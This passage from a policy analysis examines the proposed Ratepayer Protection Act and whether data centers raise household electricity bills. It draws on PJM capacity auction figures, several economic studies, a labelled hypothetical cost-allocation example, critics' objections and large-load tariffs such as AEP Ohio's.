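Adopting a standard did not always settle the underlying problem either. One of the six standards calls for rates to reflect, "to the maximum extent practicable," the cost of serving each class of customers. PURPA directs regulators applying it to account for how a utility's total costs change when it adds capacity to meet peak demand. At least 32 states had endorsed this principle of cost causation by the early 1980s. But the standard applies to whole classes and only requires what is "practicable," so commissions could adopt it and keep using average-cost pricing within a class. The Ratepayer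 Protection Act's standard is more specific because it deals with individual customers and particular upgrades, but commissions would have had similar discretion in deciding which upgrades were necessary.

Net metering, one of five standards added in 2005, shows how hard it is to separate the effect of a federal hearing requirement from what states were doing anyway. More than 30 states already had net metering when Congress was debating it, according to Dotson. *Net metering in play in multiple US states* (Vucetic 2016) reported that 45 states and the District of Columbia had adopted it by April 2016. The federal standard may have prompted some of the fewer than 15 states that adopted it in between, but solar panels also became much cheaper over that period.

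EIA's *Smart Grid Legislative and Regulatory Policies and Case Studies* (2011) noted that some states declined another 2005 standard, on smart meters and prices that vary by time of day, because their utilities already offered such prices. A count of adoptions would therefore make that standard's results look worse than they were. Similarly, a state that refused the Ratepayer Protection Act's standard might have had a stricter rule of its own.

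Congress added four more standards in 2007, on energy efficiency and the smart grid, which uses digital equipment to monitor and control power flows. Drafting errors in that law left commissions unsure of some of the numbering and deadlines. ADS's *Demand Response & Smart Grid* (2012), a state-by-state review of policy from July 2011 to May 2012, covered state work on the two smart grid standards. It found a lot of activity but widely different approaches. This suggests that commissions did not simply ignore the standards, though it does not show that the federal requirement caused the activity.

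The latest two standards date from November 2021. One would have utilities promote demand response, in which customers cut their use when the grid is under strain, and the other covers electric vehicle charging. States had two years to decide on both. The charging standard is the closest precedent for the Ratepayer Protection Act, because it calls for states to consider rates that recover the marginal cost of delivering power to a new kind of load. There seems to be no national count of how many states accepted the marginal-cost provision.

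The evidence suggests that forced hearings sometimes change policy. They can bring an idea to a commission that has ignored it, and they give consumer groups a way to obtain information and a written explanation. They are much less likely to persuade a commission that sees cheap power as a way to attract data centers. In 1978, Congress was also presenting ideas that many utilities had not tried, such as time-of-day prices, whereas by 2026 any commission with a large data center in its state had probably heard the arguments about who should pay.

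PURPA's system for tracking state commissions' decisions has lapsed. The 1978 law required commissions to report them for each utility to the Secretary of Energy every year for about a decade, and required the Secretary to send Congress a summary. Congress did not restart those reports when it added standards in 2005, 2007 and 2021. The Ratepayer Protection Act would not have restarted them either, so no federal official would have had to find out how many states had adopted its standard.

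## Whether data centers raise household bills

Data centers have raised household bills in some places, most clearly in the PJM region since June 2025. For the country as a whole up to 2024, one group of economists estimates that data centers raised residential rates by about 2%, while another estimates that they lowered them by several percent. Models project increases through 2030, and the size of those increases depends mostly on how quickly companies can build power plants and lines.

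Data centers can raise or lower other customers' bills. They add to demand in regional markets for capacity and energy, which raises the price everyone pays there. They can also leave other customers with part of the cost of new lines or stranded equipment. But they can lower the average price by sharing the cost of the existing grid.

### Capacity prices in PJM

Every power plant that PJM selects in a capacity auction receives the same price for each megawatt it promises to keep available. If PJM expects more data centers, it has to buy more capacity, which raises the price that both old and new plants receive. Suppliers pass that cost on to households, even where no utility has built anything for a data center.

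In PJM's capacity auction for the year that began in June 2025, the price rose to nine times its previous level. The State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026) lists the auction prices. Monitoring Analytics (2026), PJM's independent market monitor, calculates how much existing and expected data centers added to the cost of each auction. Its president, Joseph Bowring, gave the trade publication Utility Dive his estimate for the latest auction.

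| Year of supply (June to May) | Price per megawatt per day | Total cost | Cost due to data centers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | – | – |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion | $9.3 billion |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | $16.1 billion | $7.3 billion |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | $16.4 billion | $6.5 billion |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | $16.4 billion | $6.3 billion |

Data centers account for $29.4 billion, or 46%, of the $63.6 billion in capacity costs from PJM's four auctions starting with 2025/26. Their share fell from almost two-thirds in the first auction to 38% in the latest. This drop doesn't show that pressure on supply eased, because PJM capped the price in the last three auctions, which limits how much extra demand can raise it. Utility Dive reported that the 2026/27 auction would have cost $3.2 billion, or 20%, more without the cap.

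Once the price reaches the cap, more demand increases the shortage rather than the price. For 2027/28, PJM bought 6,517 megawatts less than it needed to meet its reliability standard, according to PJM's *2027/2028 BRA Reserve Target Shortfall Report*. PJM attributed the gap to data center growth and supply chain problems.

High capacity prices are supposed to attract new power plants, which would eventually bring the price down. New Jersey's investigators concluded that investors were holding back because they could not tell how much data center demand would appear or how PJM would change its market rules. According to the American Public Power Association, the next auction, for 2029/30, was due in December 2026. It is the last of the four auctions that the price cap covers.

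Data centers have already added to bills. In the first seven months of 2026, they added $10.48 per megawatt-hour to PJM's wholesale power costs through the capacity market, or 9% of the total, according to market monitor figures reported by Utility Dive (2026). That is about 1 cent per kWh, or $9.43 a month for a household that uses 900 kWh and pays the average capacity cost.

Many households pay more or less than this. They tend to use a lot of power when the whole system peaks, which raises their share of capacity costs. But PJM (2026) notes that suppliers with their own power plants or long-term contracts are not exposed to the auction price for that capacity, so their customers may pay much less.

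### Wholesale energy and gas prices

Energy prices contributed more than capacity to the recent increase in PJM's costs. Wholesale power cost $114.50 per megawatt-hour in the first half of 2026, up from $76.16 a year earlier, according to MyChesCo's *PJM Power Costs Jump 50% as Data Centers Drive Capacity Surge* (2026). Percentages from Monitoring Analytics (2026) imply that energy prices caused about 61% of the increase, capacity 34% and transmission 3%. The monitor added that data centers did not cause all of the rise in capacity costs, but its $10.48 figure leaves out any effect they had on energy prices.

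Energy prices rise with demand because grid operators use the cheapest available plants first, and the most expensive plant they need generally sets the price for all of them. *Processing Power* (Kay, Reaser and Taylor, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, estimated data centers' effect on prices with an hourly model of US power plants. It subtracted data centers' estimated use from demand between 2021 and September 2025 and recalculated which plants would run. By its estimate, data centers raised wholesale prices by 2% to 6% on average, depending on how heavily they used their capacity. Energy makes up about half of the retail price, so the paper assumes a retail effect half as large, or 1% to 3%.

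The effect differed widely by region. Data centers added about $5 per megawatt-hour in the area that includes most of Virginia and the Carolinas, an increase of more than 10%. In the Pacific Northwest they added about $4. In Texas, which had the second-largest concentration of data centers, they added less than $1, probably because companies there had built so much new supply. The highest estimate for California was under 75 cents.

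For a household that uses 900 kWh a month, $5 per megawatt-hour comes to $4.50 a month. Few households in Virginia or the Carolinas would have paid all of it, because utilities there own most of their power plants and charge customers what those plants cost to run. Kay and colleagues estimate that data centers raised the amount generators earned above their running costs by $12.6 billion over the period. About $5.6 billion of that went to companies in market regions, which could keep it. The researchers would expect the rest, earned in regions with traditional utilities, to be returned to customers eventually.

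The model probably overstates the past effect in one respect, because it assumes that the same power plants would have existed without data centers. Owners might have closed some of those plants or never built them. The model also leaves out capacity payments and the cost of new lines.

For 2028, Kay and colleagues estimate a wholesale price increase of about 20% if companies complete 60% of the data center capacity they have announced. The increase would be about 50% if companies completed all of it and ran it continuously, which Kay and colleagues consider highly improbable. By their rule of thumb, a 20% wholesale increase would raise retail prices by around 10%. That would add about $17 to a monthly household bill of $168, the cost of 900 kWh at EIA's forecast price for 2027.

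Data centers could also raise heating bills by raising the price of natural gas. In *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026) calculated that power plants burned about 2% of US natural gas in 2024 to supply data centers. They expected the effect on gas prices to be small because exports tie the US market to a much larger world market. If data centers reach 11.8% of US electricity use in 2030, as Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory projects, the same calculation puts their share of US gas at nearly 5%. Watten and coauthors also note that the 2026 blockade of the Strait of Hormuz filled US export terminals to capacity, which cut the domestic market off from the world market again. As long as that lasts, new domestic demand has a stronger effect on US gas prices.

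### New lines and local equipment

Since large data centers add little to the cost of neighborhood wires, the main risk from new equipment lies in the regional transmission network.

*Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (Zhou, Xia and colleagues, 2026) estimates those costs for Texas. The researchers, from Oregon State University and the federal National Laboratory of the Rockies, modeled 371 data center projects totaling 38.9 gigawatts by 2030, of which about 8 gigawatts already operate. The projects would require $32.4 billion in transmission upgrades, or $2.7 billion a year. Data centers would pay about $0.8 billion of the annual cost and other customers the rest.

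Under the study's main assumptions, data centers would raise household electricity costs by 1.64 cents per kWh in summer, or $14.76 a month for a household that uses 900 kWh. Transmission accounts for 0.52 cents of the increase and wholesale energy prices for the other 1.12 cents. If Texas left data centers out when it divided transmission costs among customers, the transmission part would rise to 0.75 cents. The wholesale part would stay the same because it depends on data centers' demand, not on how regulators divide transmission costs.

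Building new gas plants next to the data centers would reduce the total to 0.92 cents per kWh, mostly by lowering wholesale prices. It would save much less on transmission, since the network would still need extra lines to keep working when one fails. The cost also depends on location. Adding 5 gigawatts of data centers near Austin would require $137 million a year in new plants and lines, compared with $252 million near Childress, a small town in the Texas Panhandle.

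The 1.64-cent figure uses 2023 weather, and weather from 2019 through 2022 gives totals as high as 2.26 cents. The figure also leaves out part of what generators earn during shortages. When the researchers included Texas's actual system for paying generators when reserves run low, the wholesale part alone was 0.81 cents with 2023 weather and 2.34 to 2.89 cents in the other four years. The headline figure may therefore be too low if companies build everything they have announced. The model covers only May to October and uses a synthetic transmission network, so the researchers do not present it as a forecast of actual bills.

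Transmission costs have had a smaller effect on recent prices. In PJM they rose by 5.6% between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, much more slowly than energy or capacity costs. Much of the transmission cost of today's data center boom has yet to reach bills, because new lines take years to plan and build and customers then pay for them over decades.

### Spreading fixed costs over more sales

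A data center can lower other customers' bills where the grid has spare capacity, by sharing the cost of existing equipment. The energy consulting firm E3 (2026) argues that data centers are well suited to this because they use power steadily, but only under the right grid conditions and rate structures.

Watten and colleagues provide the strongest statistical evidence that this has happened. Two of the three authors work at the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a nonprofit that gets much of its funding from utilities. They compared residential prices across states from 2015 to 2024. Companies may put data centers in states where they already expect low prices, which could make a simple comparison misleading, so the authors used the government's 1947 plan for the interstate highways. Fiber-optic cables tend to follow those highways and data centers tend to follow the cables, but the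 authors argue that the plan has no other connection to today's electricity prices once they account for each state's population and economic output.

With this method, the paper finds that a 10% increase in a state's data center capacity lowered residential prices by about 0.4%. It calculates that data center growth between 2019 and 2024 reduced the average residential customer's rates by 6%.

The 6% estimate is uncertain. The effect was half as large when the authors used only data from 2019 to 2024. Because the highway plan never changes, they could use it only to compare different states in the same region, not to track one state as data centers arrived. Those states may differ in ways the authors did not measure. When they compared each state with itself over time, without the highway plan, the effect was close to zero. These results are better evidence that data centers did not raise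 average state prices through 2024 than that they lowered prices substantially.

By contrast, *Who Pays for Growth?* (Meeks, Pless and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from an energy policy center at MIT, found that data centers raised residential rates by 2.1% and average rates for all customers by 2.7%. The study linked the arrival of data centers between 2010 and 2024 to individual utilities' prices and investments. At the 2025 average price, 2.1% is about $3.25 a month for a household using 900 kWh. The increase was concentrated among investor-owned utilities, where it averaged 5.6%. These utilities also received approval for larger rate bases. Both findings fit such companies' incentive to build. Price effects were smaller where data centers led to better use of existing equipment.

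The two results can both be true, because a state average can hide an increase at one utility if most people in the state buy power from others. A utility may also raise rates to pay for new equipment when data centers first arrive, while the benefit of sharing that equipment builds up over several years. Watten and colleagues found signs of such a delay, since year-to-year changes in data center capacity had no immediate effect on prices. Data on individual utilities are more direct evidence of whether a particular utility passes costs on to its customers than state averages are.

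A working paper from the Georgia Institute of Technology, described in E3's *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026), found a small average increase in retail rates in a subset of US counties after their first data center opened. E3 cautioned that more work was needed to estimate the effect of today's much larger clusters.

### Paying for demand that may not appear

Stranded costs are harder to measure because most of the largest data centers are new or not yet built. Watten and colleagues warn that if utilities build for data centers that use less power than expected, the benefit they found would reverse.

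PJM's capacity market gives an early idea of what uncertain demand can cost. Data centers accounted for $6.5 billion of the cost of the December 2025 auction, and $6.2 billion of that came from facilities that did not yet exist but might open by the 2027/28 supply year, Utility Dive reported. Over the three auctions through that date, forecast growth in data center demand added $21.3 billion, or 45% of the total cost. The power plants exist and other customers can use them, so this money is not a stranded cost in the usual sense. But the auction set the price in advance, so households would pay more from June 2027 even if many of the data centers opened late.

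### Why the studies disagree

The main studies measure different prices in different places and periods.

| Study | Institution | Place and period | Price studied | Effect of data centers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meeks and colleagues | MIT working paper series | US utilities, 2010–2024 | Residential | Up 2.1% |
| Watten and colleagues | EPRI; Watershed, a software company | US states, 2015–2024 | Residential | Down 6% from 2019 to 2024 |
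| Kay and colleagues | Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas | US, 2021–2025 | Wholesale energy | Up 2% to 6% |
| Monitoring Analytics | PJM's market monitor | PJM, three auctions for 2025–2028 | Capacity | Up $23.1 billion |
| Zhou and colleagues | Oregon State University; a federal laboratory | Texas, 2030 | Wholesale energy and transmission | Up 1.64 cents per kWh |

The most important difference is whether the grid has capacity to spare. Watten and colleagues believe that new demand cost less to serve than the current average nearly everywhere in the period they studied. But they assume in their model that companies can build new supply freely, which was no longer a safe assumption by 2026. They themselves list a backlog of gas turbine orders, a shortage of transformers, high tariffs on Chinese solar equipment and stalled federal approvals for wind and solar projects.

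Rhodium Group's *Caught in the Current* (2026) concludes that proposed data centers have contributed to those shortages of key grid equipment. As a result, even a utility with no data centers can pay more for a transformer. None of the estimates in the table isolates this cost. Rhodium Group also finds that growth in electricity demand has coincided with lower electricity prices nationally, but that the size of the planned data centers may change that relationship.

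In Texas, data centers' effect on electricity prices could grow quickly. Kay and colleagues found that data centers had added less than $1 per megawatt-hour to wholesale prices there by 2025, while Zhou and colleagues expect them to add about $11 by 2030. These findings are compatible because Texas had spare supply in the first period and would need new plants in the second. In Zhou and colleagues' model, even a quarter of the planned data centers would raise wholesale costs by $6.70 per megawatt-hour, well over half of the increase from all of them. Once the spare capacity is gone, prices have to rise enough to pay for new plants, and every customer pays the higher price on all the power they use.

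Comparing states also misses costs that cross state lines. Data centers use more than 20% of Virginia's electricity, and its prices rose at close to the average rate through 2024. But a data center in Virginia can raise the capacity price in New Jersey, since both states are in PJM. A comparison between them would treat New Jersey as a state where prices rose without many data centers. Watten and colleagues looked for effects on neighboring states and found none that were statistically significant, though they acknowledge that their method worked poorly for that test. Their data and those of Meeks and colleagues also end in 2024, before PJM's high capacity prices took effect in June 2025.

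Differences in state regulation explain some of the remaining gap. Meeks and colleagues found larger price increases in restructured states, where households are more exposed to wholesale markets. In other states, most bills don't reflect the cost of a new plant until the utility has built it and the state commission has approved new rates.

A December 2024 report by Virginia's legislative auditor, the Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC), found that the rates then in force divided costs appropriately among customers. It also projected that rapid data center growth could add $14 to $37 a month, before inflation, to a typical household's costs at Dominion Energy, the state's largest utility, by 2040. People can quote the report to argue either that data centers are harmless or that they are not, but its findings don't conflict, because a fair division of costs does not prevent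 the total from rising.

A literature review from Columbia University, *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States*, identifies timing as the main risk. Companies can build data centers faster than anyone can build the power plants and lines to serve them, and households could pay for the shortage until supply catches up.

### Other causes of higher prices

General inflation accounts for most of the increase in electricity prices since 2019. Residential rates rose by 33% between 2019 and 2025, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's July update, *Retail Electricity Price Trends and Drivers* (2026), as summarized by Utility Dive (2026). After adjusting for inflation, the average price for all types of customer rose by only 3%, and most of that increase came between 2024 and 2025, when real prices rose by 2.6%. Before adjusting for inflation, residential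 rates rose faster than commercial rates, which increased by 26%, and industrial rates, which increased by 27%.

Because the real price has been stable, data centers cannot have caused most of the 33% increase, though electricity is still harder to afford for households whose incomes have not kept up with inflation. *Retail rate trends in the US* (2026), by the consulting firm Charles River Associates, similarly finds that rates rose in line with inflation over the past ten years, and warns that national averages hide large regional differences.

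California is the clearest example of electricity prices rising for reasons other than data centers. Its average price rose by nearly 40% between 2021 and 2024, mostly because of wildfire costs, according to research that Watten and colleagues cite. Over roughly the same period, data centers added less than a tenth of a cent per kWh to the state's wholesale energy price, even in Kay and colleagues' highest estimate. Storm repairs and replacing old local lines also raise bills, mainly through distribution charges.

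The effect of gas prices is harder to separate from that of data centers, because each makes the other worse. Russia's invasion of Ukraine raised gas prices in 2022, and wholesale electricity prices followed. Kay and colleagues found that data centers had their largest national effect that summer, adding $1 to $5 per megawatt-hour, because the extra gas plants needed to supply them were so expensive to run. Removing the data centers or lowering gas prices would each have eliminated part of the 2022 rise in wholesale prices, and those parts overlap.

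### Three widely repeated figures

Many accounts of the dispute mention a 267% increase in electricity costs near data centers. The number comes from a 2025 Bloomberg News analysis of wholesale prices at individual points on the grid. It is the largest increase Bloomberg found, and it compares a single month with five years earlier, when the pandemic had depressed prices. An increase near a data center was not necessarily caused by it. Household bills would have risen by a much smaller percentage, since energy accounts for only about half of the retail price.

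A second common claim is that data centers will add $70 a month to household bills in the PJM region by 2028. PJM has already held the capacity auctions for that year, and the resulting costs are far too low to produce such an increase. Customers in the region use about 810 billion kWh a year, based on the first half of 2026. Spread evenly over that use, the entire $16.4 billion cost of an auction comes to 2 cents per kWh, or about $18 a month for a household using 900 kWh. A household that uses twice its average amount of power when the system peaks might pay $36. The market monitor attributes 38% of the latest auction's cost to data centers, so they would account for $7 to $14 of the monthly charge.

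Energy and transmission costs would have to account for the other $56 or more. That would take a very large increase, because 900 kWh of wholesale power, including capacity and transmission, cost about $103 in the first half of 2026. The $70 figure is best read as an estimate of what could happen if prices rose far above their 2026 level.

In a December 2025 letter to technology companies, three Democratic senators wrote that data centers and cryptocurrency mining would raise the average US electricity bill by an estimated 8% by 2030. Rinehart (2026), in *Data Centers Make Easy Targets For Rising Energy Bills*, quotes the letter as an example of unfair blame. The estimate comes from a Carnegie Mellon University model. Kay and colleagues criticize the model for assuming fixed growth rates instead of tracking where companies plan to build, but their own middle estimate for 2028 is slightly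 higher, at a retail increase of around 10%. The 8% figure is therefore plausible as a projection, but it does not measure how data centers have already affected bills.

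## What the bill could and could not change on a household bill

In a state that adopted the standard in full, data centers would pay for the upgrades they made necessary. Other customers' bills could still go up or down, depending on market prices and how much data centers pay toward the existing grid. The standard does not set either of these.

### An illustrative example

The numbers in this example are invented. A utility has 1.2 million customers with a combined peak demand of 2,000 megawatts. They pay the full cost of its existing plants and lines, $500 million a year. A 500-megawatt data center connects, and the utility builds upgrades for it that cost $72 million a year. The region's capacity price also rises by $50 per megawatt-day. The data center pays for its own energy and capacity, and energy prices stay the same.

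The other customers need 2,000 megawatts of capacity, so a price increase of $50 per megawatt per day costs them $36.5 million a year (2,000 × $50 × 365). How much they pay for plants and lines depends on the commission.

Under average-cost pricing, the commission could divide all costs by share of peak demand. The data center accounts for 500 megawatts of the new 2,500-megawatt peak, or 20%. Other customers pay 80% of the upgrades, or $57.6 million, and another $36.5 million for capacity, but their share of the existing costs falls by $100 million. Overall, their costs fall by $5.9 million.

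The commission could instead charge the data center for all of the upgrades plus 20% of the existing costs, or for the upgrades alone.

| Yearly change for other customers | Average-cost pricing | Upgrades plus a share of existing costs | Upgrades only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upgrades | +$57.6 million | $0 | $0 |
| Existing plants and lines | −$100 million | −$100 million | $0 |
| Capacity | +$36.5 million | +$36.5 million | +$36.5 million |
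| Total | −$5.9 million | −$63.5 million | +$36.5 million |
| Average per customer | −$5 | −$53 | +$30 |
| Data center pays for plants and lines | $114.4 million | $172 million | $72 million |

The average covers shops and factories as well as homes, so a typical household's change would be somewhat different.

The last two columns both satisfy the Act's cost rule, which in the U.S. House of Representatives text requires a rate "designed to recover" the full, incremental cost of upgrades. But the average customer's bill differs by $83 a year between them. If the commission treats incremental cost as a minimum, it can also charge the data center for the existing grid, which benefits all other customers. If it treats incremental cost as the whole charge, other customers are $35 worse off than under average-cost pricing, and the data center saves $42.4 million a year.

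Latta calls the bill a "baseline standard" in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Chairman Guthrie, Chairman Latta, and Rep. Evans on the Introduction* (2026), which supports treating incremental cost as a minimum charge. A commission could keep the data center on its normal rate for the existing grid and add a separate charge for upgrades. The data center's owner might object to paying the full cost of new equipment while also helping to pay for the existing grid. A bill in the North Carolina General Assembly comes closer to treating incremental cost as the whole charge, since it calls for data center rates "commensurate to" the utility's full marginal cost of serving them.

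### When average-cost pricing becomes the worst option

The ranking depends on the price of the upgrades. Suppose everything else in the example stays the same.

| Yearly cost of upgrades | Average-cost pricing | Upgrades plus a share of existing costs | Upgrades only |
|---|---|---|---|
| $36 million | −$29 | −$53 | +$30 |
| $72 million | −$5 | −$53 | +$30 |
| $125 million | +$30 | −$53 | +$30 |
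| $144 million | +$43 | −$53 | +$30 |

If the data center's upgrades cost more than $125 million a year, other customers pay less when the data center pays only for its upgrades than when the utility pools all costs. At $125 million, new equipment costs $250,000 per megawatt a year, the same as existing equipment. Below that amount, the data center lowers the average cost, and pooling shares some of the savings with other customers.

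*Large-Scale Data Center Integration in Power Systems* (2026) notes that prices for new plants and lines have risen well above the cost of existing equipment still on utilities' books. Customers have also paid off part of the older equipment. When new equipment costs more than existing equipment, average-cost pricing shifts costs to households, and the standard would help them even if the data center paid nothing toward the existing grid.

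The break-even point also depends on which existing costs the data center shares. Large data centers connect directly to the transmission system, so a commission might exempt them from the cost of neighborhood wires. If only $200 million of the existing costs covered equipment the data center used, its 20% share would be $40 million instead of $100 million. With upgrades at the original $72 million, average-cost pricing would add $45 to the average customer's yearly bill. Charging the data center for the upgrades alone would add $30, and charging it for both the upgrades and its share of existing costs would save the customer only $3.

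The 20% share comes from choosing to divide costs by peak demand. According to E3's *Large loads and data centers*, data centers typically use 80% to 90% of their maximum power on average, compared with 30% to 40% for households. If the other customers' use were as uneven as that of households, dividing costs by energy use instead would raise the data center's share to about 38%. If costs are divided by peak demand, a data center that ran on its own generators during the peak hour could reduce its share to almost nothing.

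### A data center that uses less power than planned

Average-cost pricing looks much worse if the data center never reaches 500 megawatts. If it peaks at 200 megawatts, it accounts for 9% of the total peak and pays $52 million toward plants and lines. The other customers pay the remaining $520 million, which is $20 million more than before the data center arrived. With the higher capacity cost, the average customer pays $47 more a year instead of $5 less.

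If the data center closes and the utility finds no other use for the upgrades, the other customers could owe the full $72 million, or $60 each, on top of any increase in capacity costs. The standard is most valuable in this case, because a contract with a minimum payment and enough security would keep both the $20 million and the $72 million off other customers' bills. However, the standard leaves the details of those terms to the commission.

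### Prices that the standard does not reach

The $36.5 million increase in capacity costs is the same in all three columns of the first table. A higher capacity price applies to every megawatt customers need, including the 2,000 megawatts they needed before the data center arrived. The data center pays the increase on its own 500 megawatts, about $9.1 million a year, and the standard does not require it to pay more.

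A capacity price increase of $137 per megawatt-day would cancel the $100 million that other customers save when the data center shares existing costs. PJM's price rose by $241 in 2025. An increase that large would cost the average customer in the example $147 a year and turn the $53 saving into a $63 increase.

One 500-megawatt data center would not cause such a jump in a market as large as PJM's. The increase would come from supply and demand across the region, so customers would pay it even if their own utility had refused to serve the data center. If the whole $50 increase in the example would have happened anyway, the data center lowers the average bill by $35 under average-cost pricing, by $83 if it pays for upgrades and a share of existing costs, and not at all if it pays only for upgrades.

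Household bills also depend on wholesale energy prices, which the example holds constant. Each increase of $1 per megawatt-hour adds $10.80 a year to the bill of a household that uses 900 kWh a month, if its supplier passes on the full amount. An increase of $5 per megawatt-hour would add $54, slightly more than the $53 saving.

The standard would have the least effect on generation costs in restructured states, where utilities own only the wires and rarely build the generation upgrades it covers. In Zhou and colleagues' model of Texas, higher wholesale prices would add about $10 a month to the bill of a household using 900 kWh a month, even if data centers paid for every transmission upgrade.

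Reducing market prices would take a different measure. The PJM Legislators Collaborative, a group of state legislators in the region, has asked PJM to exclude large customers' demand from its capacity auctions until they bring their own new supply. It also wants PJM to cut power first to large customers that have not done so if there is a shortage. A rule like this could prevent some or all of the $30 increase in the example, depending on how much of the increase came from data centers.

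### Preventing an increase and lowering a bill

A measure can save customers money without lowering their bills. In the example with $144 million in upgrades, average-cost pricing adds $43 a year to the average bill. If the data center pays only for its upgrades, the increase is $30. The standard saves the customer $13 a year, but the customer sees only the $30 increase.

News coverage of the Ratepayer Protection Act sometimes confused lowering bills with preventing increases. *This New Data Center Bill Would Do More* (Hawkins, 2026), published on the technology site BGR, had a headline about making "Energy Bills Go Down," but its summary described an attempt to stop data centers from making bills "skyrocket," which is closer to what the Act would do. CBS News' *House passes bill to shield Americans from data center energy costs* also described the aim as protection from potential costs.

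The Act could do little to lower the bills customers already pay. Its standard covers only requests and agreements made on or after enactment, so the cost of equipment built for earlier data centers would stay in everyone's rates. It would not refund past charges or reduce what customers pay toward storm repairs, wildfire costs or fuel.

New data centers could lower bills by helping to pay for the existing grid, but the standard does not require that. EIA expects the average residential price to rise by half a cent per kWh in 2027, which would add $54 a year to the bill of a household using 900 kWh a month. A $53 saving would offset almost all of that increase, so customers might not notice it.

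Any benefit would also take years to arrive. States would have two years to decide on the standard, and utilities would then need time to sign contracts and build equipment before other customers avoided any of the cost.

### Food & Water Watch's objections

The environmental group Food & Water Watch opposes the bill and wants Congress to pass a moratorium on new data centers. The group's policy director, Mitch Jones, said in a June statement, *So-Called AI Data Center “Ratepayer Protection Act” is Egregious Handout* (2026), that the bill would "do nothing" to protect people from soaring electricity rates. The group published a more detailed critique, *The “Ratepayer Protection” Act Won’t Protect Us from Data Centers* (2026), in August.

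Food & Water Watch objects that no state would have to adopt the standard, and that adopting it would not guarantee lower costs. The bill's text supports both points. In the original example, other customers pay $30 more under a rate that fully complies with the standard. But households can be better off if their state refuses the standard. In the same example, a state that kept average-cost pricing would have saved them $5 because the upgrades were cheap.

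The group also argues that data centers could raise gas and wholesale electricity prices without having to pay for the effect on other customers. This is its strongest objection, since both of the Act's rules apply only to upgrades. They would not cover the $36.5 million capacity increase, for example. However, Food & Water Watch goes too far in writing that the bill would "foist" these costs onto the public. Customers would pay them with or without the Act, which would add to them only if it led to more data centers.

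Food & Water Watch expects the bill to make utilities more willing to serve data centers, because someone else would carry the financial risk. In a June letter to the House energy subcommittee's leaders, Food & Water Watch (2026) and more than 100 other groups made a similar argument about a package of seven bills that included the Act. They conceded that some of the bills might protect consumers from "certain direct utility costs," which is hard to reconcile with Jones's claim that this one would do nothing.

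The Act does not provide faster permits or priority connections, and its security rule would make some projects harder to start. Whitney Muse, an energy consultant and former Department of Energy official, told the subcommittee in April that the draft's provisions on security and contract termination would help reduce speculative projects and stranded costs (Muse, 2026, *Testimony of Whitney Muse*). Muse still had concerns about the 100-megawatt threshold. Fewer speculative requests could leave utilities more time and grid capacity for companies that have enough money to build, so the Act might lead to fewer proposals but more data centers opening.

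The effect on developers' costs depends on the commission. In the original example, a data center that paid for upgrades and a share of existing costs would pay $57.6 million a year more than under average-cost pricing, which is not a handout. If it paid only for upgrades, it would pay $42.4 million a year less than under average-cost pricing, and Food & Water Watch's description would have some merit. The Data Center Coalition's opposition to the narrowed bill suggests that the industry did not expect a windfall, though the coalition had supported the earlier version, which had the same cost rule.

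More construction could raise or lower bills, depending on which costs the data centers pay. Suppose the standard led the utility to accept a second, identical data center, with another $72 million in upgrades and another $50 increase in the capacity price. If both data centers paid only for their upgrades, the average customer would pay $61 a year more than before either arrived. If they also paid their share of the existing grid's costs, the customer would pay $78 a year less than before, because the two data centers would cover a third of those costs. A moratorium would prevent the increase in the first case, but it would also prevent the saving in the second.

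Food & Water Watch also says that the bill protects utility executives and shareholders rather than ratepayers. Shareholders would benefit from the security if the commission would otherwise have refused to let the utility charge customers for abandoned equipment. If the commission would have allowed the charge, the security would protect other customers, who would each have paid up to $60 a year in the example.

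Many of the group's complaints concern harms other than higher electricity bills. Data centers can use scarce water, pollute the air and take over farmland, and the Act addresses none of this. A moratorium would prevent such harm from new sites while it lasted, which no electricity rate can do.

### The sponsors' aim

Supporters can reply that much of this criticism judges the bill by a goal it was not written to meet. The Office of Rep. Fedorchak said the bill would help states weigh rules that keep the costs of new data centers off existing customers' bills. The standard does well by that measure in the example, because it removes $57.6 million in upgrade costs from other customers' bills, or $48 per customer, whether or not the commission also charges the data center for the existing grid.

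The sponsors and their allies sometimes described the aim more broadly. In its June announcement, the House Energy and Commerce Committee said the bill aimed to keep families from paying for grid upgrades "and electricity demand." The statement from Fedorchak's office also included a promise to protect Americans from rising electricity costs. The standard could not fully achieve either goal because it leaves out the effect of demand on market prices.

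Chris Harto, who manages sustainability advocacy at Consumer Reports, called the bill "insufficient" to make companies cover the full cost of data centers but "a useful step in the right direction." When Castor urged the committee to approve the bill in July, she called it "an important first step" and said Congress should do more to lower energy bills. She wanted lawmakers to help connect more of the cheap, clean power waiting to join the grid, which could reduce the market prices that the standard does not cover.

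## What states had already done

By the time the House voted on the Ratepayer Protection Act in September 2026, utilities in most states had adopted or proposed special terms for very large customers. They usually put these terms in a large-load tariff, a published set of prices and contract rules for every customer above a certain size. A utility could negotiate the same terms in confidential contracts, but the Smart Electric Power Alliance's *What is a Large-Load Tariff?* argues that a tariff makes them more transparent and consistent.

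### How a large-load tariff works

A utility that builds for a data center risks the customer using less power than it asked for or leaving early. Under a typical tariff, the customer reserves capacity and pays for a minimum share of it every month, even if it uses less. The contract requires these payments for a minimum number of years, and a customer that leaves early pays an exit fee that replaces some of them. Collateral, such as a deposit or a bank guarantee, covers the payments if the customer can't. Some utilities also put these customers in a separate rate class, so the commission can calculate the cost of serving them as a group and set their rates to cover it.

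Under the *Data Center Tariff* of AEP Ohio, the state's largest utility, a data center that reserves 200 megawatts but uses only 100 must pay for 170. Each month, a customer of that size pays for at least 57.5 megawatts plus all its reserved capacity above 75 megawatts, up to a ceiling of 85% of its total reserved capacity. The formula gives 182.5 megawatts, which the ceiling lowers to 170. At a hypothetical price of $10 per kilowatt a month, the data center would owe $1.7 million a month instead of $1 million for the power it uses. Under the utility's earlier tariff, which had a 65% minimum according to the law firm Vorys, it would have owed $1.3 million.

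If keeping the 200 megawatts available costs the utility $2 million a month, the 85% minimum cuts the shortfall from $1 million to $300,000, which other customers or shareholders still have to cover.
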